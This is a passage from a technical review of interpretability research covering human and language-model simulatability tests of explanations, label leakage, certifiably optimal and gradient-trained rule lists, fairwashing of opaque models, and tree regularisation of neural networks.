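In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the true answers and the network's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw up to 32 inputs with their outputs and predicted the output for an altered version of each, first without explanations of the original outputs and then with them. Half of the alterations changed the output, so always predicting the original output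 would score 50%.

The table gives the change in accuracy after students saw the explanations, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. Every prediction counts twice, once under its task and once under its type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
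| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundaries | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 comparisons, one would probably look significant even if no explanation had any effect, so the evidence for these two gains is modest. The evidence that the other explanations don't work is no stronger, because the intervals for most of them include gains of more than ten points. The prototype method is itself a neural network, so the students who used it were predicting its outputs, not those of the network that LIME explained.

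Two of the film reviews show how explanations helped or failed. The network classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment". The altered version kept both words, and the output stayed the same. With LIME or prototypes, students got five of six answers right, compared with three of six before they saw the explanations. The other review began "A bittersweet film", and its anchor was the word "bittersweet". The altered version replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and students could conclude nothing from it. Across all the explanations for this review, only seven of 13 answers were right.

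Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite received the highest ratings on both tasks, although the composite produced no clear gain in accuracy. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better after seeing explanations they had rated highly. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for census records. A useful relationship is still possible within these ranges, but the results don't justify using ratings in place of a prediction test.

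### What later experiments changed

Later researchers kept the baseline but changed much of the procedure. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that the same students always saw the same inputs without explanations before seeing them with explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. They also object to showing people the true answers, which the task doesn't require. In their own experiments, with 1,150 people, each participant saw only one condition, and explanations appeared during training but not in the test.

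In a control that earlier studies lacked, some participants received heatmaps that marked visually striking parts of an image and had nothing to do with the model. If these had helped as much as real explanations, the benefit would have come from seeing any heatmap at all.

The control heatmaps didn't help much on any task, but how much the real ones helped varied widely. One model told huskies from wolves by the background of the photograph. By the third session, people predicted its outputs with 63% accuracy without explanations, 61% with the control and 84% with the best method. On images of leaves, which are hard for non-experts to classify, the figures were 79%, 80% and 86%. On a set of ordinary photographs, half of which the model had misclassified, no method beat the baseline overall. Colin and colleagues found that standard measures of faithfulness did not predict these differences.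 A better predictor seemed to be how hard it was for people to identify what the model was using in the highlighted area. For example, a heatmap over a dog's face is harder to turn into a simple rule than one over snow, because the model could be using many different features of the face.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could change an example during training and see the model's new output and explanation. In the test, they still predicted the model's output only slightly better than by guessing. Explanations didn't improve their accuracy, even for a linear model that adds up a weight for each word.

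In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how correct the explanations were. They invented the data and the classifier, so they knew exactly which part of each time series determined the output. The 200 participants saw heatmaps that overlapped with this part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They practised on 20 cases with feedback and then predicted 20 more. People did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Less correct heatmaps reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the classifier, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants predicted well above chance.

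In this experiment, participants' own ratings tracked their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. In practice, people rarely know whether an explanation is correct, so they can't tell whether to trust their sense of having understood it.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Label leakage means an explanation gives away the answer without showing how the model reaches it. If a lender's network attaches the note "This applicant is not creditworthy", anyone can predict a refusal, but the note contains no reason for it. For methods such as LIME, researchers can avoid the problem by testing people on inputs that come without explanations. This test is less suitable when a language model explains one of its own answers in a sentence, because the sentence may not apply to any other input.

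Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, therefore show each explanation with its own input and correct for leakage afterwards. Their simulator is T5, a language model they trained to predict another model's outputs. It makes three predictions for every example: one from the input and the explanation, one from the input alone, and one from the explanation alone. An explanation counts as leaking if the last of these is right. With 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

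```
gain = prediction from input and explanation − prediction from input alone

score = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations
             + average gain for the others)
```

Suppose there are 100 loan decisions and 80 of the explanations leak.

| | Leaking | Not leaking |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 80 | 20 |
| Right from input alone | 56 | 12 |
| Right from input and explanation | 80 | 10 |
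| Average gain | +30 points | −10 points |

Without the correction, accuracy rises from 68% to 90%, a gain of 22 points. The adjusted score is 10 points, because the explanations that don't reveal the decision make predictions worse.

The correction can reverse a ranking of explanations. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the simulator predicted 92% of one language model's answers when given the model's explanations, and 90% of people's answers when given theirs. After the correction, the model's explanations scored −1.3 and the human ones scored 14.7.

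To check the method, three of the researchers acted as the simulator for 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated with T5's at 0.53, but the gains on individual examples correlated at only 0.29. Of the 214 explanations T5 classed as not leaking, 87 gave the answer away to the human readers. Hase and colleagues also collected 902 ratings from online workers. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked, which is another reason to distrust ratings.

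The score has two weaknesses. It gives equal weight to the explanations that leak and those that don't, however many are in each group. In one dataset, about 97% of the human explanations leak, so the remaining 3% determine half the score. The test for leakage also can't distinguish an explanation that restates the output from one that gives a decisive reason. "This applicant missed a payment" is enough to predict a refusal by a lender that follows the four loan rules, so it would count as leaking even though it is the model's actual reason. Hase and colleagues accept that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad, and good human explanations usually leak.

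An explanation that only highlights words in the input can also leak the model's output through its choice of words. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) show simulators the most important words or phrases of each test input, on the grounds that these add no information to the input. But if a review contains both "funny" and "sucks", highlighting only "funny" suggests that the model considered it positive. The best explanations raised the simulators' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and false classifications, by up to 7.9 points.

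### Language models as simulators

Tests on people are slow and expensive. Hase and colleagues had to make 1,800 predictions themselves to check less than 1% of their data. Many researchers now use models as simulators instead, which raises the question of whether the same explanations help models and people.

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), trained simulators reproduced the main trend in Hase and Bansal's forward test, where LIME helped more than the other methods. Without explanations, however, the simulators correctly predicted between 82% and 89% of the outputs, depending on how many examples they had trained on, compared with 71% for the students. A simulator can therefore be useful for comparing explanations even if its accuracy is a poor guide to how well people would do.

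#### ALMANACS

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is an automatic test for explanations of language models. It consists of yes/no questions on 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. The questions have no agreed right answer, so a simulator can't predict the model's answers just by knowing the subject. Each question is made by filling in a template with five blanks, and some of the phrases used in the test never appear in the training examples.

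The simulator was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. For each test question, it received the ten most similar training questions with the tested model's answers and, except in the baseline, explanations of those answers. It never received an explanation for the test question itself, so the explanation could not leak the answer. Mills and colleagues compared GPT-4's predicted probability of a "yes" with the tested model's actual probability, mainly using KL divergence, which is zero if the two probabilities match and grows as they move apart.

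They tested four kinds of explanation on two small language models: similar questions with different answers, reasons the model wrote, and two methods that list important words. None of the four reliably improved on the baseline of no explanation. The average divergence without explanations was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it was 0.09 or 0.10 for the first model and between 0.08 and 0.10 for the second.

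GPT-4 might have been unable to use explanations, so the researchers also tested it on a model they understood completely, a linear formula with five variables. The divergence was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a vague description of which variables mattered and in which direction, and 0.16 with the weights and the values of all the phrases from the training examples. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation, and it benefited most from one that was close to a complete procedure. This makes it less likely that the other explanations failed only because GPT-4 couldn't use explanations.

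Ten people made predictions for 375 of the questions, and no explanation clearly helped them overall either. Some explanations did help on single topics. For hiring decisions, for example, the model's own reasons helped people but not GPT-4. GPT-4 was more accurate than the people on almost every topic. Mills and colleagues conclude that the test can supplement human studies but can't replace them.

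#### ConSim

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rank concept-based explanations, which describe patterns in a network's internal activity, usually with a few words each. For a network that identifies people's professions from short biographies, one concept might be described by the words "teeth" and "dentistry", and the explanation would show how strongly that concept supports the output "dentist".

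The simulator first reads a description of the task, which can include the concepts that matter most for each class. It next studies 20 example texts with the network's output for each and sometimes the concepts behind that output. It then predicts the network's outputs for 20 new texts, which come without explanations. The network misclassifies half of the 40 texts, so that a simulator gains no advantage by solving the task itself. Each explanation has a baseline that uses the same prompt without the concepts.

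GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, completed 24,560 combinations of datasets, networks, explanations and prompts for about $7. In its results, three of the concept-finding methods ranked above the no-explanation baseline and two ranked below it. Two versions of Google's Gemini produced similar rankings. The rankings show how often one method beat another, but not by how much. With the real class names in the prompts, the researchers found no difference between prompts with and without explanations, and they suspected that GPT-4o-mini was ignoring the concepts. Explanations produced a clear gain once the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0".

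### Simulators that solve the task themselves

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues, a partly different team with the same lead author, examined both results. They repeated the ConSim experiments with four newer simulators and more datasets, and also tested two other kinds of explanation, lists of important words and written reasons. With three of the simulators, concept explanations raised accuracy by only one to three percentage points in most comparisons, and the other two kinds helped less or not at all. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, was less accurate with explanations than without them.

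The small gains don't seem to be due to a lack of room for improvement, because the three better simulators scored only about 64% to 68% on average. Poché and colleagues propose that simulators mostly solve the original task themselves instead of predicting what the network would do. Several observations support this:

- With nothing but the task description and the class names, simulators matched more than 70% of the network's outputs on several datasets. Across all prompts, with or without examples and explanations, pairs of prompts led to the same answer 77% to 90% of the time.
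- On film reviews from the website IMDB, every simulator gave the true answer more than 90% of the time when it had only the task description and class names. The same answers matched the network's outputs only about half of the time.
- One method described dentists by the words "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", as a concept that counted against the class. Another used "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" as a concept in its favour. Both led to an average score of 71.2% on a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons.
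- Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly is hard.

Telling the simulators explicitly to reproduce the network's output, even if they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves that simulators ignore explanations. The explanations may instead contain little that a simulator could use, or both problems may occur together.

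Hiding the class names was meant to stop simulators from solving the task. To test this, the researchers introduced a baseline explanation whose only concept for each class is the name of the class, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0". This explanation contains no information about how the network classifies biographies or which mistakes it makes, but it lets the simulator translate the labels back and solve the task as before.

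The baseline's average score was 2.2 percentage points above that of the best real method and 13.8 points above that of prompts without explanations. When the real class names were visible, it scored within 0.2 points of prompts without explanations. Real concepts may therefore have raised scores when the names were hidden partly by giving clues about the names. Removing the names from the explanations wouldn't be enough to prevent this, since "teeth" and "dentistry" identify the class just as well.

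Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the network's mistakes, because a simulator that just solves the task will mispredict the network's output on these. They also recommend including a baseline that only leaks the class names, and choosing new or difficult tasks that simulators can't solve from what they already know. Researchers should use several simulators, preferably capable ones, report each one's results separately, and repeat the test enough times to show the size of the effect as well as its significance. A check with a known formula, like the one in ALMANACS, would also be useful because it shows whether a simulator can use an explanation at all.

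The simulators in the 2026 study had at most about 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning step by step. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task, so the problem might remain.

### What a good score establishes

Suppose an explanation raises readers' accuracy at predicting a model's output well above a matched baseline, on cases where knowing the true answer doesn't help, and the researchers have ruled out leakage. The explanation then contains information about the model that these readers could use on inputs like those in the test. The result may not extend to other readers. In the check by Hase and colleagues, people were better at predicting people's answers and models were better at predicting models' answers, by an average of 13 percentage points.

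Even such a result doesn't show that anyone could compute the output from the explanation alone, because readers also have examples of the model's behaviour, knowledge of the subject and an ability to spot patterns. With LIME, students correctly predicted about 82% of the network's outputs on census records, up from 71%, but a LIME formula fitted to one person's record isn't a procedure for computing the output for another's. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, some people accurately predicted the classifier's outputs but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. Their method of prediction wasn't the model's rule, and the heatmaps didn't state a rule.

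A test of strict simulability would have to remove every source of information except the explanation. The experimenter could replace input and output names with arbitrary labels, withhold all examples, and ask the reader to carry out only the steps in the explanation. A heatmap would fail this test because it contains no steps to carry out, even if it had helped people in a prediction test.

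## Requiring the model to be a rule list

Designers can avoid explaining an opaque network by searching only among models that people can run by hand, such as rule lists. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation is exactly faithful. However, the best rule list for a task may be less accurate than the best model of any kind.

### How CORELS finds the best list

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) presents CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best rule list on a set of training cases and proves that no other list is better. CORELS produced the three-rule list that predicts arrests in Broward County.

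CORELS works with yes/no inputs, so designers must first divide numbers such as age into ranges. A separate program then lists candidate conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male", and keeps those that hold for enough of the training cases. CORELS chooses only which conditions to use and in what order. Each rule predicts the more common answer among the training cases that meet its condition and no earlier one, and the default predicts the more common answer among the remaining cases.

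CORELS looks for the list with the lowest score:

```
score = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules
```

CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest score, which is the error rate plus λ for each rule, not counting the default. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule raises the score as much as misclassifying another 1% of the cases. A list with three rules and an error rate of 12% scores 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. If a fourth rule lowers the error rate to 11.5%, the score rises to 0.115 + 0.04 = 0.155, so CORELS chooses the shorter list. The fourth rule would have to bring the error rate below 11% to lower the score. With λ at 0.001, the scores would be 0.123 for three rules and 0.119 for four, so CORELS would choose the longer list.

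Scoring every list separately soon becomes impractical. With 28 candidate conditions, the number that *Fairwashing* used for a set of census records, there are about 12 million lists of up to five rules. With 100 candidates there are about nine billion. CORELS therefore uses branch and bound, a search method that discards whole groups of options at once. It groups lists by their opening rules. Rules added later can't change the output for a case that an earlier rule has already caught, so the mistakes of the opening rules are permanent:

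```
lowest possible score = share of cases the opening rules get wrong
                        + λ × number of opening rules
```

Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best list so far scores 0.15. If two opening rules already misclassify 14% of all cases, every list that starts with them scores at least 0.16, and CORELS can discard them all. Several other bounds reduce the search further:

- If two opening rules misclassify 12.5% of cases, their lowest possible score is 0.145, so the two rules plus a default might still win. A third rule would raise the minimum to 0.155, so CORELS skips all longer lists that start this way.
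- A default on its own is wrong for at most half of the cases and therefore scores at most 0.5. The best list can't have more than 50 rules, because the penalty alone would exceed that. Once CORELS has found a list that scores 0.15, the limit falls to 15 rules.
- Every rule in the best list must catch at least 1% of the cases. Deleting a rule saves 0.01 and can only add mistakes on the cases it caught. Leaving out conditions that hold for fewer cases than this therefore can't exclude the best list.
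- The same opening rules catch the same cases in any order, and leave the same cases for later rules. CORELS keeps only the most accurate order. Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of realistic size without this step.

The search ends when CORELS has examined or eliminated every list. With hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, it generally finds the best list in seconds and proves it is the best within about ten minutes.

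The CORELS proof covers only the training data, the chosen λ and the candidate conditions. If the designers cut age at 20 and 23, for example, it doesn't cover lists that cut age at 21. The proof is still useful when the best list is inaccurate, because the designers then know they need different conditions, more rules or a different kind of model. A greedy method, which adds one rule at a time without reconsidering earlier choices, leaves them unsure whether a better list exists.

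### What the length penalty leaves out

The number of rules is an imperfect measure of the reader's work, because a later rule applies only when no earlier rule does. The third loan rule, "if high debt, refuse", covers only applicants with high debt, no missed payments and no high income. Someone who read it alone would wrongly refuse an applicant with high debt, no missed payments and a high income. The penalty is the same for the third rule as for the first, even though a reader can apply the first after a single test.

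The order of the rules can also change the reader's work without changing the score. Suppose a list has three one-condition rules that never overlap. They catch 10%, 20% and 60% of cases in that order, and the default takes the other 10%. The average path length is 2.6 tests. Reversing the rules reduces it to 1.6 without changing any output. Both lists have the same score, so CORELS does not favor the one with the shorter average path. A designer could fix this after training by choosing the order with the shortest average path among those that give identical outputs.

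For some lists, the order of the rules doesn't affect the output. All three rules in the Broward County list predict an arrest, so a reader who finds any match knows the prediction. The penalty also doesn't depend on how many conditions each rule contains, although designers can limit this number when they choose the candidate rules.

### Falling and Bayesian rule lists

A falling rule list gives a probability instead of a yes/no answer, and the probabilities must never rise from one rule to the next. Chen and Rudin (2018), in *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists*, learned the following list from a bank's marketing records. It estimates the probability that a client will open a term deposit, a savings account with a fixed term.

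| First rule that matches | Probability |
|---|---|
| Last campaign succeeded, no credit in default | 0.65 |
| Aged 60 to 99, no credit in default | 0.28 |
| Aged 17 to 29, no housing loan | 0.25 |
| At least two contacts before this campaign, no housing loan | 0.23 |
| One contact in this campaign, no housing loan | 0.14 |
| At least two contacts before this campaign, higher education | 0.13 |
| Everyone else | 0.07 |

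The order makes the list quicker to use for some purposes. Someone looking for clients with a probability of at least 20% needs only the first four rules, because all the later rules give probabilities below 20%.

Chen and Rudin minimise a weighted error rate plus a fixed cost per rule, as CORELS does, but consider only lists that meet the falling requirement. They prove that, in an optimal list, every rule before the default has a probability above the threshold for predicting "yes". A client who matches any rule therefore gets a "yes", and a reader needs the order of the rules only to find the probability.

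The requirement can exclude useful lists. In one of Chen and Rudin's examples, 14 of 19 training cases are positive. Of the 11 cases that meet a condition, eight (73%) are positive, compared with six (75%) of the eight that don't. The list can't start with this condition, even though the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. Chen and Rudin therefore also propose "softly falling" lists, which relax the requirement.

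Bayesian rule lists use a prior, a probability assigned to each list before the method sees the data, which designers can use to favour short lists. *Directional Decision Lists* (2015) describes a common way to find good lists, in which the method mines a large collection of rules and then explores combinations of them by random sampling, but mining so many rules takes much more computation than greedy learning. A badly chosen prior can also reduce accuracy, as Xu, Walter and Vreeken note in *Neural Rule Lists* (2025), and random sampling doesn't prove that the result is the best list. Chen and Rudin mention as an advantage that people can average the predictions of many sampled lists, but a reader would then have to run every list to get the output.

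### Learning a rule list by gradient descent

Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers slightly in the direction that reduces its error. It doesn't work directly on a rule list because small adjustments don't show which direction reduces the error. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes no output, and occasionally flips one completely. Xu and colleagues solve this by training a smooth version of a rule list, called NeuRules, and gradually turning it into an ordinary one.

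They first make the thresholds smooth. The condition that *x* lies between *a* and *b* gets a degree of truth between 0 and 1:

```
truth = 1 / (1 + e^((a − x)/t) + e^((x − b)/t))
```

The temperature *t* controls how gradual the change is. For the condition "aged between 45 and 66" and a temperature of one year, the truth value is 0.73 at age 46 and 0.27 at age 44. At a tenth of that temperature, the values are almost exactly 1 and 0. Training starts at a high temperature and lowers it while gradient descent adjusts the bounds *a* and *b*, so nobody has to choose the age ranges in advance.

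The second step is to decide which conditions belong to each rule. Each condition has a weight, and a kind of weighted average combines the conditions' degrees of truth. The rule is fully true only if every condition with a positive weight is fully true, and a weight of zero removes a condition. In a simpler version, one false condition made the rule false and stopped gradient descent from changing the weights, so training could not remove harmful conditions. Xu and colleagues added a small constant that keeps the rule's truth slightly above zero. Without the constant, the average F1 score fell by 0.35.

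Finally, each rule gets a priority. A strict list would use only the matching rule with the highest priority, but early in training the model blends the outputs of several rules, so even low-priority rules can improve and move up. A second temperature gradually reduces the blending. After training, the method fixes the thresholds, keeps the conditions with positive weights and sorts the rules by priority, which produces an ordinary rule list. Any difference in behavior between this list and the smooth version affects accuracy but not fidelity, because the final list is the model.

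Xu and colleagues compared NeuRules with eight other methods on 22 datasets with yes/no outputs, allowing ten rules. NeuRules had the highest average F1 score, 0.79, and took 46 seconds on average. CORELS had a reported average of 0.63, with no score on seven datasets because it hadn't finished after 24 hours. Much of the gap comes from three datasets on malware and phishing, where CORELS scored between 0.07 and 0.33 and NeuRules scored at least 0.90. On the other 12 datasets that CORELS finished, it averaged about 0.69 and NeuRules about 0.75.

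Xu and colleagues have no smooth way to add or remove a rule, so the designer has to set the number of rules in advance. Length is therefore a fixed limit instead of a penalty. This limit doesn't restrict how many conditions the rules contain. In *TT-SPARSE*, Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) ran NeuRules on 14 datasets with yes/no outputs and counted between 18 and 902 conditions per list.

### Rules that a person has to add up

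Other methods trained by gradient descent also produce readable rules, but don't stop at the first match.

TT-Sparse, a method by Soegeng and colleagues, trains small units that each take a few yes/no inputs, add up their weights and output "true" if the total is above zero. After training, a program lists a unit's output for every combination of its inputs and converts the list into the shortest equivalent logical formula. A unit that had learned the loan model's points would become "no missed payment and high income, or no missed payment and low debt". The full model adds up a weight for each true formula, weights for single inputs and a constant.

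The formulas are certain to match the units only on combinations that occur in the training data, although Soegeng and colleagues call the conversion exact. The program fills in the other combinations in whatever way makes the formula shortest. Suppose no applicant in the lender's training data had both a missed payment and a high income. The loan formula would then shrink to "high income, or no missed payment and low debt", which approves the late payer from the earlier examples, whom the original unit refuses. If the lender keeps using the original network, the formulas are an explanation that can be wrong about unusual applicants. Their fidelity is exact if the lender makes decisions with them instead, because they are then the model.

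FLARE, the method in Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, uses fuzzy conditions, which can be partly true even after training. In one example, the condition "young" is 0.92 true of a 27-year-old, so a rule worth 1.13 points adds 1.04 to the score. Another 28 rules are each at most 0.10 true of this person, but a reader must include them to get the exact score. The standard version averages eight models of 120 rules each. A smaller version has about 33 rules, with 1.4 conditions each on average.

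Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent*, offer a choice between adding up fuzzy rules and using only the strongest one. The second option resembles a rule list, but a reader has to calculate the strength of every rule to find the strongest.

| Model | How the rules produce an output | What a reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
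| CORELS, falling rule lists, NeuRules | the first match decides | test rules until one matches |
| Fuzzy rules, strongest decides | the highest weighted truth wins | calculate and compare all the rules |
| TT-Sparse | weights of the true formulas, added up | test all the formulas, then add |
| FLARE | weights times degrees of truth, added up | calculate all the rules, multiply, then add |

All of these models state a complete procedure, so a reader with enough time could run any of them by hand. A reader may need only pen and paper to get a yes/no answer from a small TT-Sparse model. On a heart disease dataset, TT-Sparse models had 11 conditions on average. FLARE's small version is probably too hard for most people to compute by hand, since many participants in the study by Slack and colleagues failed to compute a weighted sum of at most five inputs. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez acknowledge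 that they did not measure human understanding.

Soegeng and colleagues treat 50 conditions as the limit of human understanding and cite Lage and colleagues for it. Lage and colleagues found that people took longer over complex rules, but did not find a size at which accuracy dropped sharply. Counting conditions also doesn't distinguish a list, where a person can stop at the first matching rule, from a sum that uses every rule.

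### What the restriction costs in accuracy

On some tasks, requiring a rule list does not measurably worsen predictions. Angelino and colleagues report that their lists matched random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the Broward County data. They report the same result for police records used to predict whether a stop and search will turn up a weapon.

The average loss in performance is larger. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared methods on 42 datasets, each with two to 11 possible outputs. The table shows macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the possible outputs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

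| Method | Type of model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | sum of many trees | 78.8 |
| Random forest | many trees combined | 77.8 |
| FLARE, standard | sum of up to 960 fuzzy rules | 77.7 |
| FLARE, small | sum of about 33 fuzzy rules | 74.0 |
| Logistic regression | weighted sum of inputs | 73.7 |
| CART | one decision tree | 73.5 |
| CLASSY | rule list | 68.6 |
| CORELS | rule list | 65.9 |
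| NeuRules | rule list | 65.8 |

The three rule lists score 10 to 13 points below CatBoost, while the standard version of FLARE scores only about one point below it. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also found that random rules with learned weights were more accurate than every earlier gradient-trained rule learner they tested. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from weighing evidence from many rules. A rule list can't do this because it stops at the first match, which makes it quick to run but may also make it less accurate.

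NeuRules ranked first in its own paper but is near the bottom of this table. The two comparisons use different datasets and versions of F1, and may also differ in tuning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* warns that comparisons published with a new method can unintentionally favour it, and this warning applies to all four papers on gradient-trained rules. Soegeng and colleagues disclose that they work for a company that uses TT-Sparse commercially.

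How well a rule-based model performs compared with an opaque one depends on the task. TT-Sparse had a higher AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) than TabM, an opaque neural network, on five of the 14 datasets with yes/no outputs, including the ones on heart disease and diabetes. Its AUC was 8 to 12 percentage points lower on four others. These figures don't measure how much requiring a first-match list reduces performance, because TT-Sparse adds up its rules.

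*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, limiting standard decision trees to a depth of six. On tasks with yes/no outputs, the trees' scores largely overlapped with those of most other interpretable methods. When the output was a number, trees did clearly worse than the best methods, which add up a curve for each input or search for a mathematical formula. The benchmark contains no rule lists or opaque models, so it can't show the full loss of accuracy from requiring simulability. But it suggests that shallow trees lose more accuracy when predicting numbers than when predicting yes/no outputs.

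### Images and text

Rule lists work best when each input already means something, such as an age or a number of prior offences. A photograph consists of pixels, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel stops working if the object moves slightly. Xu and colleagues leave images to future work, which they say would need conditions that extract meaningful concepts.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested a model with two stages. A neural network first detects 112 concepts in photographs of birds, and a second model uses them to choose among 200 species. The macro-F1 was 43.9 with FLARE as the second model, about the same as with logistic regression, and 23.0 with NeuRules. Even with a short rule list, only the second stage would be simulable. A reader who judges the concepts by eye may disagree with the network about the colour of a wing, and then get a different species from the same rules.

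Text causes a similar problem. A rule can test whether a film review contains "funny", but the meaning often depends on combinations such as "not funny". A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, far more candidates than the hundreds that CORELS handles.

### Rule lists fitted to an opaque model

If a rule list isn't accurate enough, a company may keep its opaque model and fit a rule list to the model's outputs. A person can apply this list just as easily, but the opaque model still makes the decisions. *Fairwashing* shows that the list can agree with the model on most cases and still hide how unfairly the model treats a group.

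The researchers trained random forests on the Broward County records and on census records, using the census records to predict high incomes. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a given prediction. They looked for rule lists that agreed with the forests but appeared fairer, and chose the list with the highest fidelity among those with at most half the forest's unfairness.

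| Data | Groups compared | Forest's unfairness | List's unfairness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Broward County | by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The census result is more worrying, because a list that disagrees with the model on a quarter of cases is a poor explanation. An auditing tool ranked being male as the second most important input to the census forest but the least important input to the list.

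High fidelity can't prevent this, because a few disagreements are enough if they all favour the same group. Suppose a lender's model approves 30% of 500 men and 17% of 500 women, a difference of 13 percentage points. A rule list that approves 36 of the women the model rejected, but otherwise copies its decisions, reduces the difference to 5.8 points and still has a fidelity of 96.4%.

Explanations of single decisions were even easier to manipulate. For each rejected woman in the census test where decisions on records similar to hers were noticeably unfair, the researchers found a rule list that also rejected her but treated men and women with such records equally.

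A rule list that makes the decisions itself can also be unfair, but an auditor can measure this by running it on the applicants. The company can't make the list look fairer without changing who gets a loan. It could still publish one list and secretly use another model, so the auditor should compare the list with actual decisions. If the list were wrong about a random 9.2% of cases, as the census list was, checking 20 decisions would reveal at least one mismatch about 85% of the time. But if the company has called the list an approximation, mismatches are expected, and the auditor has to check whether the errors favour one group.

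## Penalising networks that a small tree cannot imitate

A lender that wants to keep its neural network can train the network so that a small decision tree imitates it well. Many settings of a network's weights give similar accuracy, but some produce networks that are easier to imitate. Wu and colleagues favour these networks by adding a penalty that grows with the number of tests in the imitating tree. They call this tree regularisation, since regularisation is the general term for penalties that steer training towards a certain kind of model.

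### How the penalty works

A program works out the penalty for a network in three steps:

1. Run the network on the training inputs and record its yes/no outputs.
2. Fit a decision tree to these outputs, not to the correct answers, and cut off branches that don't help on separate data.
3. Calculate the tree's average path length.

Training then looks for the network with the lowest total cost:

```
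cost = prediction loss + λ × average path length
```

The prediction loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers, and λ sets the price of one test.

Suppose the lender has two candidate networks. One makes the same decisions as the four loan rules, so its tree has an average path length of 1.75. The other approves anyone with an odd number of favourable facts, so its tree needs all three tests for everyone and has an average path length of 3. The first has a prediction loss of 0.32 and the second 0.31. If λ is 0.01, adding the penalty gives totals of 0.3375 and 0.34, so the first network has the lower total. If λ is 0.001, the totals are about 0.322 and 0.313, so the second does.

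Wu and colleagues penalise the tree's path length rather than its number of nodes, because path length counts only the tests that a reader carries out. A network can therefore have a low penalty even if its tree has many leaves.

### A second network to supply the gradient

Gradient descent can't work directly on the fitted tree, for the same reason it can't work directly on a rule list. Wu and colleagues therefore use a second network, the surrogate, to estimate the tree's average path length from all the first network's weights. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use it.

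The surrogate learns from pairs, each consisting of one setting of the weights and the true path length of the tree fitted to that network. Each training step of the main network yields only one pair, while the largest network in the sepsis experiments had 41,400 weights. Wu and colleagues typically used 100 pairs at a time on real data. They added pairs from random weights and from networks trained without the penalty, dropped old pairs that no longer resembled the current network, and retrained the surrogate every 25 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

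This made training slower, but not prohibitively so. On speech data, an epoch that included surrogate training took 3,977 seconds, compared with 2,116 for a network with an ordinary penalty. Wu and colleagues say such epochs take less than twice as long, although on their sepsis data they took about two and a half times as long. Because most epochs don't include surrogate training, the average for speech was only 2,191 seconds.

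### Accuracy at a given path length

The usual penalties in neural network training are L1, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, and L2, which is based on their squares. Both can make a network's behaviour simpler, but neither is designed to produce a network that a short tree can imitate.

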